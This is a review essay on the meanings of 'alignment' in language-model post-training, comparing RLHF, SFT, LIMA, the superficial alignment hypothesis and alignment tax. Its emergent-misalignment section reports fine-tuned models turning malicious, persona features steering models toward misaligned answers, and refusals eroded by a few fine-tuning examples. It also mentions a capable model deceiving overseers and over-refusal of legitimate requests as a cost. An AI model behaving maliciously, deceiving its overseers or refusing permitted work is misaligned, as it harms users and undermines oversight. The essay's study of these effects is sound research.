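*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues at length against making people's preferences the target of alignment. Preferences may look like the natural replacement if instructions are too narrow a target, especially since preference training already uses people's judgements. The paper calls the usual approach "preferentist" and traces it to rational choice theory, which treats people as maximising a single quantity called utility.

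Their first objection is to the model of choice behind much of this work. In its common form, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(k × U), where U is the option's expected utility and k measures how consistently the person picks the better one. For two options, A and B, that gives

P(B chosen over A) = exp(k × U(B)) / [exp(k × U(A)) + exp(k × U(B))] = σ(k × [U(B) − U(A)])

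When k is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling, with utilities in place of scores. When k is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as k grows she almost always chooses the better one. The formula allows only for random mistakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's mistakes are often systematic. The way a choice is framed and the first number people hear both affect their answers. If labellers consistently overrate confident answers, collecting more labels would average out their careless mistakes but not this bias, and a reward model would learn to overrate confident answers too.

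Choices alone cannot even establish whether a person values the answers she usually picks more or less than the ones she rejects, because reversing the signs of both k and U leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. It would be absurd for her to usually pick the answers she values less, but only an assumption about people rules this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that looking for the simplest explanation does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

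Zhi-Xuan and colleagues next object that people's preferences derive from reasons, which may involve values they cannot readily convert into one another. Someone choosing between a kind and a candid response to a friend's bad poem may not think that kindness is worth a fixed amount of candour. Using a single score assumes such an exchange rate, and a record that she preferred the kind response leaves out why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to make such trade-offs, but reject it as the basis of a general-purpose assistant, partly because preferences change with time and context.

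Some familiar objections to preferences don't apply to RLHF. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient. For example, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. InstructGPT's labellers compared answers to other people's prompts under written instructions, so objections about addiction and low expectations are less of a concern. The greater risk is that a labeller misjudges what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

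Critics disagree about the replacement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would have to negotiate. The standards for a general assistant might rule out writing fake reviews, while those for a system that helps train fraud detectors could allow it to write thousands. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) follows Gabriel in making human values the main goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. Researchers could then ask people which criteria mattered in particular choices.

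Any of these targets might still require data comparing responses. A labeller who is asked which answer she likes better reports a preference, but if she is asked which is more honest, she judges the answers against a standard and might like the less honest one better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for conflating preferences with such judgements. Their distinction, which matches the one between broad and specific dimensions in Kirk and colleagues' framework, means that someone can reject preferences as the target of alignment without rejecting preference training as a method.

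### Broader definitions

Several recent papers define alignment in ways that no training step could fully satisfy. Jha and colleagues ask both what is being aligned and what it should match, and find three ideals in the literature. "Task Reliability" concerns whether a system's measurable behaviour fits what its developers intended. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT's instruction following under this ideal. "Social Judiciousness" concerns a system's effects on the society that uses it. "Takeover Avoidance" concerns what a very capable future system would try to bring about.

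They argue that these ideals compete. Reducing a model's tendency to invent facts helps with the first two but might hinder the third, because a system that understands its situation better could deceive its overseers more effectively. They infer from such cases that no single ideal can unify all three.

This inference seems too quick. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, and doctors don't conclude from this that health doesn't exist. One ideal can have parts that conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do in Askell and colleagues' definition. The conflicts show that "this makes the model more aligned" is an incomplete claim. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers name what they are aligning and the standard they are using, which would be useful even if a unifying ideal exists.

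*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) returns to the principal-agent problem, which Shapiro and Shachter had applied to software in 2002. Under its definition, misalignment arises whenever a system has the wrong objectives or one side knows something the other does not. The second condition draws attention to oversight and institutions, which training alone does not supply. Taken literally, though, that condition would make nearly every useful assistant misaligned, since people often consult an assistant because it knows something they don't.

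McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and autonomous agents express and apply values in different contexts, while balancing the demands of groups that disagree. Alignment in this sense is not a stage of post-training, because a developer could not finish it before releasing a model.

Großmann goes furthest, arguing that alignment cannot be verified once and for all because its target keeps changing, partly under the influence of AI systems. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but warns that individually aligned systems can still produce bad results together. Suppose every café's assistant refuses to write fake reviews and instead helps its owner persuade satisfied customers to post reviews. Ratings would rise everywhere and become less informative, though no assistant had deceived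 anyone or disobeyed its user. Anyone who calls this a failure of alignment must mean something other than a step in training one model.

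## Experiments comparing instruction tuning, preference training and safety training

If instruction tuning and alignment were the same process, the procedures with those names should have similar effects on a model. Experiments can test this only if they vary the training method and its goal separately. An experiment that compares training on demonstrations of good summaries with training on preferences about dangerous answers changes both at once, so it can't show which change caused any difference in the results.

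### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. To compare this with training on converted NLP datasets, they also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each. Labellers then compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. A model as good as this baseline would win about half the time.

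| Model, each built on the largest GPT-3 | Training data | Method | Wins against the SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's demonstrations, rankings and extra prompts | SFT, then RLHF | 73.4% |
| FLAN version | Converted NLP datasets | SFT | 29.8% |
| T0 version | Converted NLP datasets | SFT | 26.8% |

InstructGPT differs from the other two models in both its data and its method, so the gap between 73.4% and 29.8% cannot be attributed to preference training alone. The baseline helps to separate the two effects. Like the FLAN version, it had only SFT, but on different data, and labellers preferred it to the FLAN version about 70% of the time. InstructGPT started from the same demonstrations as the baseline and added preference training, and labellers preferred it to the baseline 73% of the time. Changing the SFT data therefore mattered about as much as adding preference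 training.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's lead over FLAN and T0 to differences in training data. NLP datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts also came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, which put the models trained on FLAN and T0 at a further disadvantage.

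Even the comparison with the SFT baseline mixes the effect of the method with the effects of more data and computation. The preference stage added tens of thousands of new prompts and the labellers' rankings, and it used about 12 times as much computation as SFT. Perhaps the labellers could have improved the model as much by spending the same hours writing more demonstrations, but the researchers did not test this. More passes over the existing demonstrations would probably not have been enough, because the SFT model had already gone through them 16 times. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the labellers who helped train it.

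Preference training made the model worse at some of the tasks Google had used to test FLAN. Scores for reading comprehension and translation from French fell below GPT-3's, a drop that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the drops but did not remove all of them.

Labellers also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The larger model had presumably learned far more in pretraining, so the labellers probably judged answers more by how a model used its knowledge than by how much it had.

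### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little training would produce that kind of improvement. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 examples, most of which came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They chose prompts on many subjects but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training, yet called the examples "alignment data".

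Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of several other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, in 65%. LIMA and text-davinci-003 came from different companies and had different base models, so the second result cannot show what preference training adds, even though it seems to favor demonstrations over preferences.

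The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and crowdworkers still tended to prefer LIMA. Both models had only SFT, so the difference came from the choice of demonstrations. In a smaller test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and once on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the answers from the model trained on filtered data half a point higher on a six-point scale.

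Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment teaches a pretrained model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can produce a forum quarrel or a school essay as readily as a helpful answer, and on this view alignment mostly teaches it which of these to produce. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The LIMA results fit this prediction, but they consist mainly of judgements about chat answers, where style matters a lot, so they are weaker evidence about skills such as arithmetic.

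### Comparing base and post-trained models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which uses "alignment tuning" to mean SFT and RLHF together. They had a post-trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%, on average over 1,000 prompts.

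The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "cannot" and "Thank". The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that stated facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed.

Lin and colleagues ran the same check on two models whose only post-training was SFT, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. In all three pairs, fewer than one token in ten fell outside the base model's top three, and the affected words were similar. This is some of the best evidence that SFT and preference training change a model's output in much the same way. One weakness is that demonstrations taken from another company's post-trained model, as Alpaca's were, can pass on the effects of preference training.

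Counting tokens can also make a large change look small. Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud, and the post-trained model begins its answer with "I cannot". The base model would have begun differently, but given those two words, it will probably continue the refusal much as the post-trained model does. Only one or two tokens count as changed and dozens as unchanged, although the user has received a refusal instead of instructions.

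Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three carefully styled examples before the user's question. On their test of 1,000 instructions, which covered helpfulness, safety and other qualities, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-Instruct and the largest Llama-2 chat model.

### Style and reasoning

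Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced judgements about chat answers with tests that have correct answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, such as mathematics or coding. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly in the form

score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Doubling a score therefore takes 2ᵇ times as many examples. The formula cannot hold for ever, since no model can get more than 100% of the answers right, but within the range they tested the curves had not flattened out as the hypothesis seemed to predict.

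The researchers also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 training examples, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set.

A further comparison shows how earlier studies could have missed this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. Researchers relying on such judgements would have concluded that the chat examples worked much better.

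Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment's effect is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers to produce a list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. A final layer, W, turns h into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues defined the superficial part of the effect as whatever can be reproduced by changing only this final layer. They kept the earlier layers of a Llama-2 base model fixed, replaced W with W + ΔW, and trained ΔW to match the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible.

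The table gives their results for the version with 7 billion parameters. Lower is better for toxicity and harm.

| Version of Llama-2 | Maths problems solved | Toxicity | Harm | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 3.84 | 34% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 1.29 | 41% |
| Base model after SFT on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 4.63 | 42% |
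| Base model with a new final layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 68% |

With the new final layer, the base model matched the chat model's safety scores exactly but made only about half its gain in mathematics. It had picked up the layout of a good solution without becoming reliable at arithmetic. When asked for the cost of a bakery order, the original base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer had bought. With the new final layer, it set out the steps as the chat model did and got each one right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

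By this measure, learning to avoid harm is the most superficial part of post-training. A final layer can only use what h already contains, so the base model must have already represented in some form that a question was dangerous. For safety, this fits the hypothesis well. But the test questions were openly harmful, and a model that refuses those might still help someone who hides a harmful purpose better.

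### Whether "superficial" can be made precise

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides have been using undefined words. Their solution is to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task. Let θ be the model's parameters and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

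C(task, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ

The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small, compressed set of parameter changes. The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many useful tasks, although a program without access to the model would have to be very long.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) was enough for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, none of the three base models in the study had scored above 29.6%.

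Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to answer the critics. They agree with Raghavendra and colleagues that a few examples do not bring a model to its best score, but argue that the program length depends on the target score, and that the last few points may require far more information than the first fifty. They reply to Chen and colleagues that changing only the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure at mathematics does not show that mathematics needs a long program.

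The replies are fair, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. They can therefore agree with Raghavendra and colleagues about every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the adaptation superficial. A short program can also make a major change. "Refuse every request" and "obey every request" are both very short, but which one a model follows matters a great deal to the people affected.

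The same study compares models before and after post-training. For the base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, scores on GSM8K stopped improving only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. For post-trained models, increasing the program's size beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training seems to make abilities easy to elicit, though it included training data for these tests, which may explain part of the effect. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of training on demonstrations from those of training on preferences. None of the tasks measured whether a model avoids harm.

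Vergara-Browne and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call models "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with work on AI safety. They say they keep "alignment" in the hypothesis's name only for historical reasons.

Two other recent papers examine which methods bring out existing abilities and which create new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this distinction doesn't match the one between SFT and reinforcement learning. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model may only make existing behaviour more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments with a one-billion-parameter model in which a little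 SFT on the form of an answer was enough preparation for reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning. The rewards came from checkable answers, so the results are limited evidence about preference training.

### When doing the task and avoiding harm conflict

The InstructGPT experiments also show that training a model to follow instructions can make it more responsive to requests for toxic text as well as respectful text. Ouyang and colleagues had models continue passages of varying toxicity. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

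Of the models labellers rated in this test, the SFT baseline was the least toxic, but they also liked it least and rated it worst at continuing the text it was given. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been giving very short or broken answers, which leave little room for anything toxic. If so, its low toxicity doesn't show that demonstrations are better than preferences at making a model harmless.

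The results also depend on OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first during training. If the labellers had put harmlessness first, the same algorithm would have rewarded different answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic named both helpfulness and harmlessness as aims when they collected comparisons, but the two can conflict, as in the café owner's request for a fake review. A labeller would probably choose a convincing review if asked which answer is more helpful, and a refusal if asked which is less harmful. Reward models fitted to these two kinds of judgement would push the café owner's assistant in opposite directions, though both would be part of preference training.

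Demonstrations can also serve either goal, instruction following or safety, as Bianchi and colleagues showed with their 500 safety examples. They added safety as a goal without changing the training method, which is a cleaner design than most, but their experiment doesn't show whether 500 preference comparisons would have worked better.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its answers safe. It handled six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and did worse when the intent was implied than when it was stated. Measuring how much the 13 examples contributed to these results would require a comparison with a model trained on only the other 987.

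Chen and colleagues found that SFT on LIMA, a dataset made for "alignment", made two Llama-2 models more harmful, although it improved their scores for mathematics and truthfulness. The smaller model's harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, and the larger one, with 13 billion parameters, became both more harmful and more toxic than its base model. The likely reason is that a base model often drifts off topic when asked dangerous questions, while a model trained to answer questions answers these too.

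### Emergent misalignment

Demonstrations on a narrow subject can affect a model's behavior well beyond that subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned post-trained models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also became toxic and behaved badly in response to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, now called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family.

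The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. The second control is more informative because the code still had flaws, but supplying them served an honest purpose. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user, and not just how to write the code.

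Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the broader effect in models that had never had safety training. They also produced it with other kinds of flawed data and with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it is not specific to SFT. It might still be partly explained by any narrow fine-tuning wearing away earlier safety training, and the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* refers to eroding "safety alignment". Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, sometimes with as few as ten examples.

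"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders to break that activity down into features that can often be interpreted. Several features corresponded to misaligned "personas", and a "toxic" persona feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples "restores alignment". The paper therefore uses "alignment" for a property that a model can lose through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and regain through more SFT.

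Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this work to four open-weight models. Training on bad examples strengthened features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those associated with safety and with being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened individual features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned. When they adjusted features in misaligned models, the rate returned almost to normal. These interventions are good evidence that the features cause the behaviour.

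The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. This evidence is less direct, because the model may not have learned a feature from the documents that activate it.

Emergent misalignment partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the villainous persona came from pretraining, fine-tuning only selected it, much as LIMA's examples selected the style of a helpful assistant. But fine-tuning changed more than the format of the model's answers. It also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions from helpful to malicious, which is superficial only in the sense that it takes little training.

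### Six preference methods compared from the inside

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared the internal effects of six preference methods. The methods were PPO; DPO; SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no copy of the starting model for comparison; KTO, which uses answers marked individually as good or bad; GRPO, which scores several answers to a prompt and compares each score with their average; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. They trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families on versions of UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference judgements.

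One of their tools was a linear probe. They recorded a model's internal activity after the preferred answer and after the rejected one, subtracted one from the other, and trained a simple classifier to tell which answer was which. If the classifier succeeds, information about the preference can be read easily from the model's activity. Another tool, the crosscoder, describes two models with one shared set of features, so researchers can see which features training kept, weakened or altered.

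KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the models' activity, while PPO and SimPO left this about the same. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in the Llama and Qwen models. The causes seemed to differ, since the crosscoders showed that DPO had changed the direction of shared features and ORPO had weakened them. ORPO also sharply reduced the activity of one selected feature in Llama and another in Qwen, but had no such effect in SmolLM.

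These internal differences were largely unrelated to how well the models answered questions. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by another language model, five of the six methods changed each model's score by less than 0.3 points out of ten. KTO, which did best on the probes, changed Llama's score from 6.33 to 6.31. The sixth method, ORPO, cut it to 2.12. Something probably went badly wrong in that run, so its internal results may reflect damage to the model more than the method. Sinha and colleagues also warn that their tools detect changes but do not establish which ones cause a behaviour, and that much larger models may differ.

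The design also limits what the study can show about instruction tuning. The models that Sinha and colleagues call "base" are public instruct models that had already been through post-training, and no model in the comparison received additional SFT alone. The study can therefore show that preference methods differ from one another, but not whether SFT differs from all of them by more than they differ among themselves. ORPO makes SFT and preference training even harder to separate, because it trains on demonstrations and preferences in a single step.

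### Why different effects do not settle the names

A better experiment would start with one base model and train four copies. Two would learn to do tasks and two to avoid harm, with one of each pair learning from demonstrations and the other from preferences. All four would use the same prompts and the same amount of labellers' time, and researchers would test every copy for both helpfulness and harm. None of the studies here does all of this. The two copies that learn from preferences would also be hard to train, because a base model often fails to answer and gives labellers little worth comparing. Developers therefore usually begin preference training from a model that has already had SFT, so they measure what preference training adds to SFT.

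Even perfect experimental results would not settle which kinds of training to call "alignment". Someone who uses the word for all post-training because of its purpose could accept that demonstrations and preferences work differently, just as running and lifting weights are both exercise but affect the body differently. Someone who reserves the word for preference training could accept that SFT often produces similar answers.

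Experiments can, however, test whether the inferences people draw from a name are correct. If SFT counts as alignment, a reader may assume that an "aligned" model is less likely to do harm than its base model. The Llama-2 models trained on LIMA's examples are a counterexample.

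## Documented confusions between the meanings of alignment

The clearest case of confusion over these terms leading to a false conclusion concerns text-davinci-002, a commercial OpenAI language model. In 2022 many people who wrote about the model believed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, but OpenAI had used a form of SFT. One widely discussed analysis blamed RLHF for the model's odd behaviour, and its author later withdrew the claim.

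### The model that had not had RLHF

The mistake began with OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT in January 2022. OpenAI wrote that it had used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, which customers use to send prompts to a model. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the InstructGPT models available to customers were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe later. So "InstructGPT" referred both to research models trained with RLHF and to products trained in another way.

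The footnote was easy to miss. Analytics India Magazine, a trade publication, reported that the InstructGPT models were the defaults on the API and that OpenAI had made them by fine-tuning GPT-3 with RLHF. A reader would assume that customers were using RLHF models.

In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published an essay about text-davinci-002 under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". (It is now Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022).) Mode collapse means that a model becomes far more certain about what to write next, so that its answers to an open-ended prompt are nearly all alike. Researchers measure this by entropy:

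entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If a model considers four words equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If training raises one of them to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, it falls to about 0.24 bits. The essay described falls of this kind between the base model and text-davinci-002, and speculated about how RLHF might have produced them.

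The same author, who writes as janus, published the correction in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which says that "multiple credible sources" had reported that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. Janus could not remember how the assumption had become a certainty, and had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Janus apologised for helping to spread the error, removed "due to RLHF" from the original post's title, and told readers of the uncorrected text to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF.

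OpenAI then published an index of its models. According to comments on the update, the index listed the method for text-davinci-002 as "FeedME", which meant SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same contrast and calls text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model.

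The observations about text-davinci-002 still held, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF. In early experiments reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, text-davinci-002 showed more mode collapse than RLHF models, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. Janus still thought, based on other examples, that RLHF also caused mode collapse.

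The correction also does not rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. When a commenter asked which models had produced the top-rated samples, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their behavior through SFT, as Alpaca did from text-davinci-003.

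Whether FeedME differs from RLHF at all depends on how strictly one defines RLHF. One comment beneath Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) complains that some people use "RLHF" only for PPO against a reward model, while others use it for any reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human reviewers, and that the broader use would include FeedME. A short calculation shows why someone might say so. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let r(y) be 1 if labellers rate the response 7 out of 7 and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the average reward is

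∇ Σ p(y | x) r(y) = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇ log p(y | x)

Responses with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the gradient, and each of the others contributes ∇ log p(y | x), as it would in SFT. Training on top-rated samples is therefore a simple kind of reinforcement learning, provided the samples come from the model being trained. OpenAI took its samples from earlier models and added human demonstrations, so its method only partly resembles reinforcement learning. That resemblance explains OpenAI's phrase "slightly different", which would be an odd description of a method that had nothing in common with RLHF.

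### "Alignment data" that includes mathematics

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that some models will reproduce the data their developers used to improve them. The paper defines "alignment data" as any targeted collection used to steer a model's behaviour or improve a specific ability, "such as mathematics, reasoning, or long-context understanding". This is broader than the title, which suggests data about values, preferences or safety.

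The researchers discuss an arithmetic question at greater length than their other examples. They gave OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so a model given only the markers tends to continue with text resembling a post-training example. The 13-billion-parameter version generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, followed by the correct answer, 5184. The model's SFT data contained the same question with different wrong options.

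Much of the paper concerns how to count such near-copies. A common measure, normalised Levenshtein similarity, is

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) ÷ (length of the longer text)

When compared by matching characters, the two versions of the arithmetic question scored 0.699, well below the 0.9 that others had used as the threshold for memorisation. Barbero and colleagues instead used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The pair scored 0.986, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that matching characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted. They chose 0.95 by inspecting examples, so that estimate depends partly on their judgement of what counts as the same question.

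They also trained a base model on data extracted in this way and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Their concern is commercial, since a developer's carefully prepared data may be its main advantage over competitors, who could obtain some of it by sampling from its model. The method relies on control over the conversation markers, which users of closed models normally lack. Someone who took "alignment data" to mean safety data might instead worry that attackers could learn which requests a model has been trained to refuse. That worry has some basis, because the abstract lists safety among the kinds of data extracted, but it isn't the paper's subject.

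Barbero and colleagues considered the name "post-training data" but rejected it because developers increasingly include mathematics and reasoning data earlier in training. They therefore treat post-training data as only a large subset of alignment data. Their definition of alignment is wider than any in the textbooks and courses, all of which at least connect alignment with what people want from a model. The paper gives its definition on the first page, so people who see only the title are the most likely to misread the term.

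### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

OpenAI used "alignment tax" for the loss of benchmark performance it reported in InstructGPT, but the phrase already had a broader meaning. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, including developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and its popularity to Christiano. The earliest work on the reading list of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* is Yudkowsky's 2017 piece "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", and benchmarks don't measure development time.

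Leike's newsletter post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three meanings of "alignment tax". His estimates for InstructGPT show how widely the tax on a single model can differ depending on which meaning is used.

| Tax | What it measures | Leike's account of InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability lost compared with an unaligned baseline | Lower scores on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, mostly restored by mixing in pretraining data |
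| Development | Researchers' time, labellers' pay, computing and other expenses | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Time from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one | About nine months, later reduced to about three for new models |

Leike's rough guess of 5–20% need not conflict with the announcement's figure of less than 2% for compute and data, because the guess also covers the people who wrote the code, managed the labellers and did the research.

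Leike preferred to express the performance tax as extra computation. A model that has become worse at a task might do as well as before if it writes two answers and someone keeps the better one. It then needs twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. He adds that writing four answers for a tenth of all tasks would be a 40% tax. By his definition the figure should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra. It would be 40% if the model had already made one attempt that was thrown away.

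The tax can also be negative. Fine-tuning sometimes raises benchmark scores, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. But Leike counts a refusal of a legitimate request as a performance tax. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2. Its cautious restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and competitors with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted, though he concedes that this is only a correlation. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a far larger one would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If such research would cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

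Experts use "tax" in both the benchmark sense and the broader sense, and the difference matters most when the tax is reported to be small. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt of invented conversations imposed "negligible 'taxes' on large models", meaning that large models did about as well with the prompt as without it on tests such as writing code. (Small models did worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them.) A reader with the broader sense in mind would conclude that aligning a large model requires almost nothing extra. The prompt did take little effort, since two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. But Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have "significant limitations" as an approach to alignment, because it may only teach a model to imitate what is in its training data.

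A benchmark can measure the "alignment tax" as the ability a model loses when developers apply an alignment technique, whether or not the technique works. The broader definition compares an unaligned system with one that is actually aligned. If a technique achieves little but leaves the model's abilities intact, the tax is zero in the benchmark sense and still unknown in the broader sense.

### Whether RLHF research is alignment research

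Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that fine-tuned language models. On 25 January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of that work on LessWrong. Some people who worry about advanced AI had come to think that RLHF was mainly a way to make products more profitable, and that calling it alignment research gave it undeserved credit.

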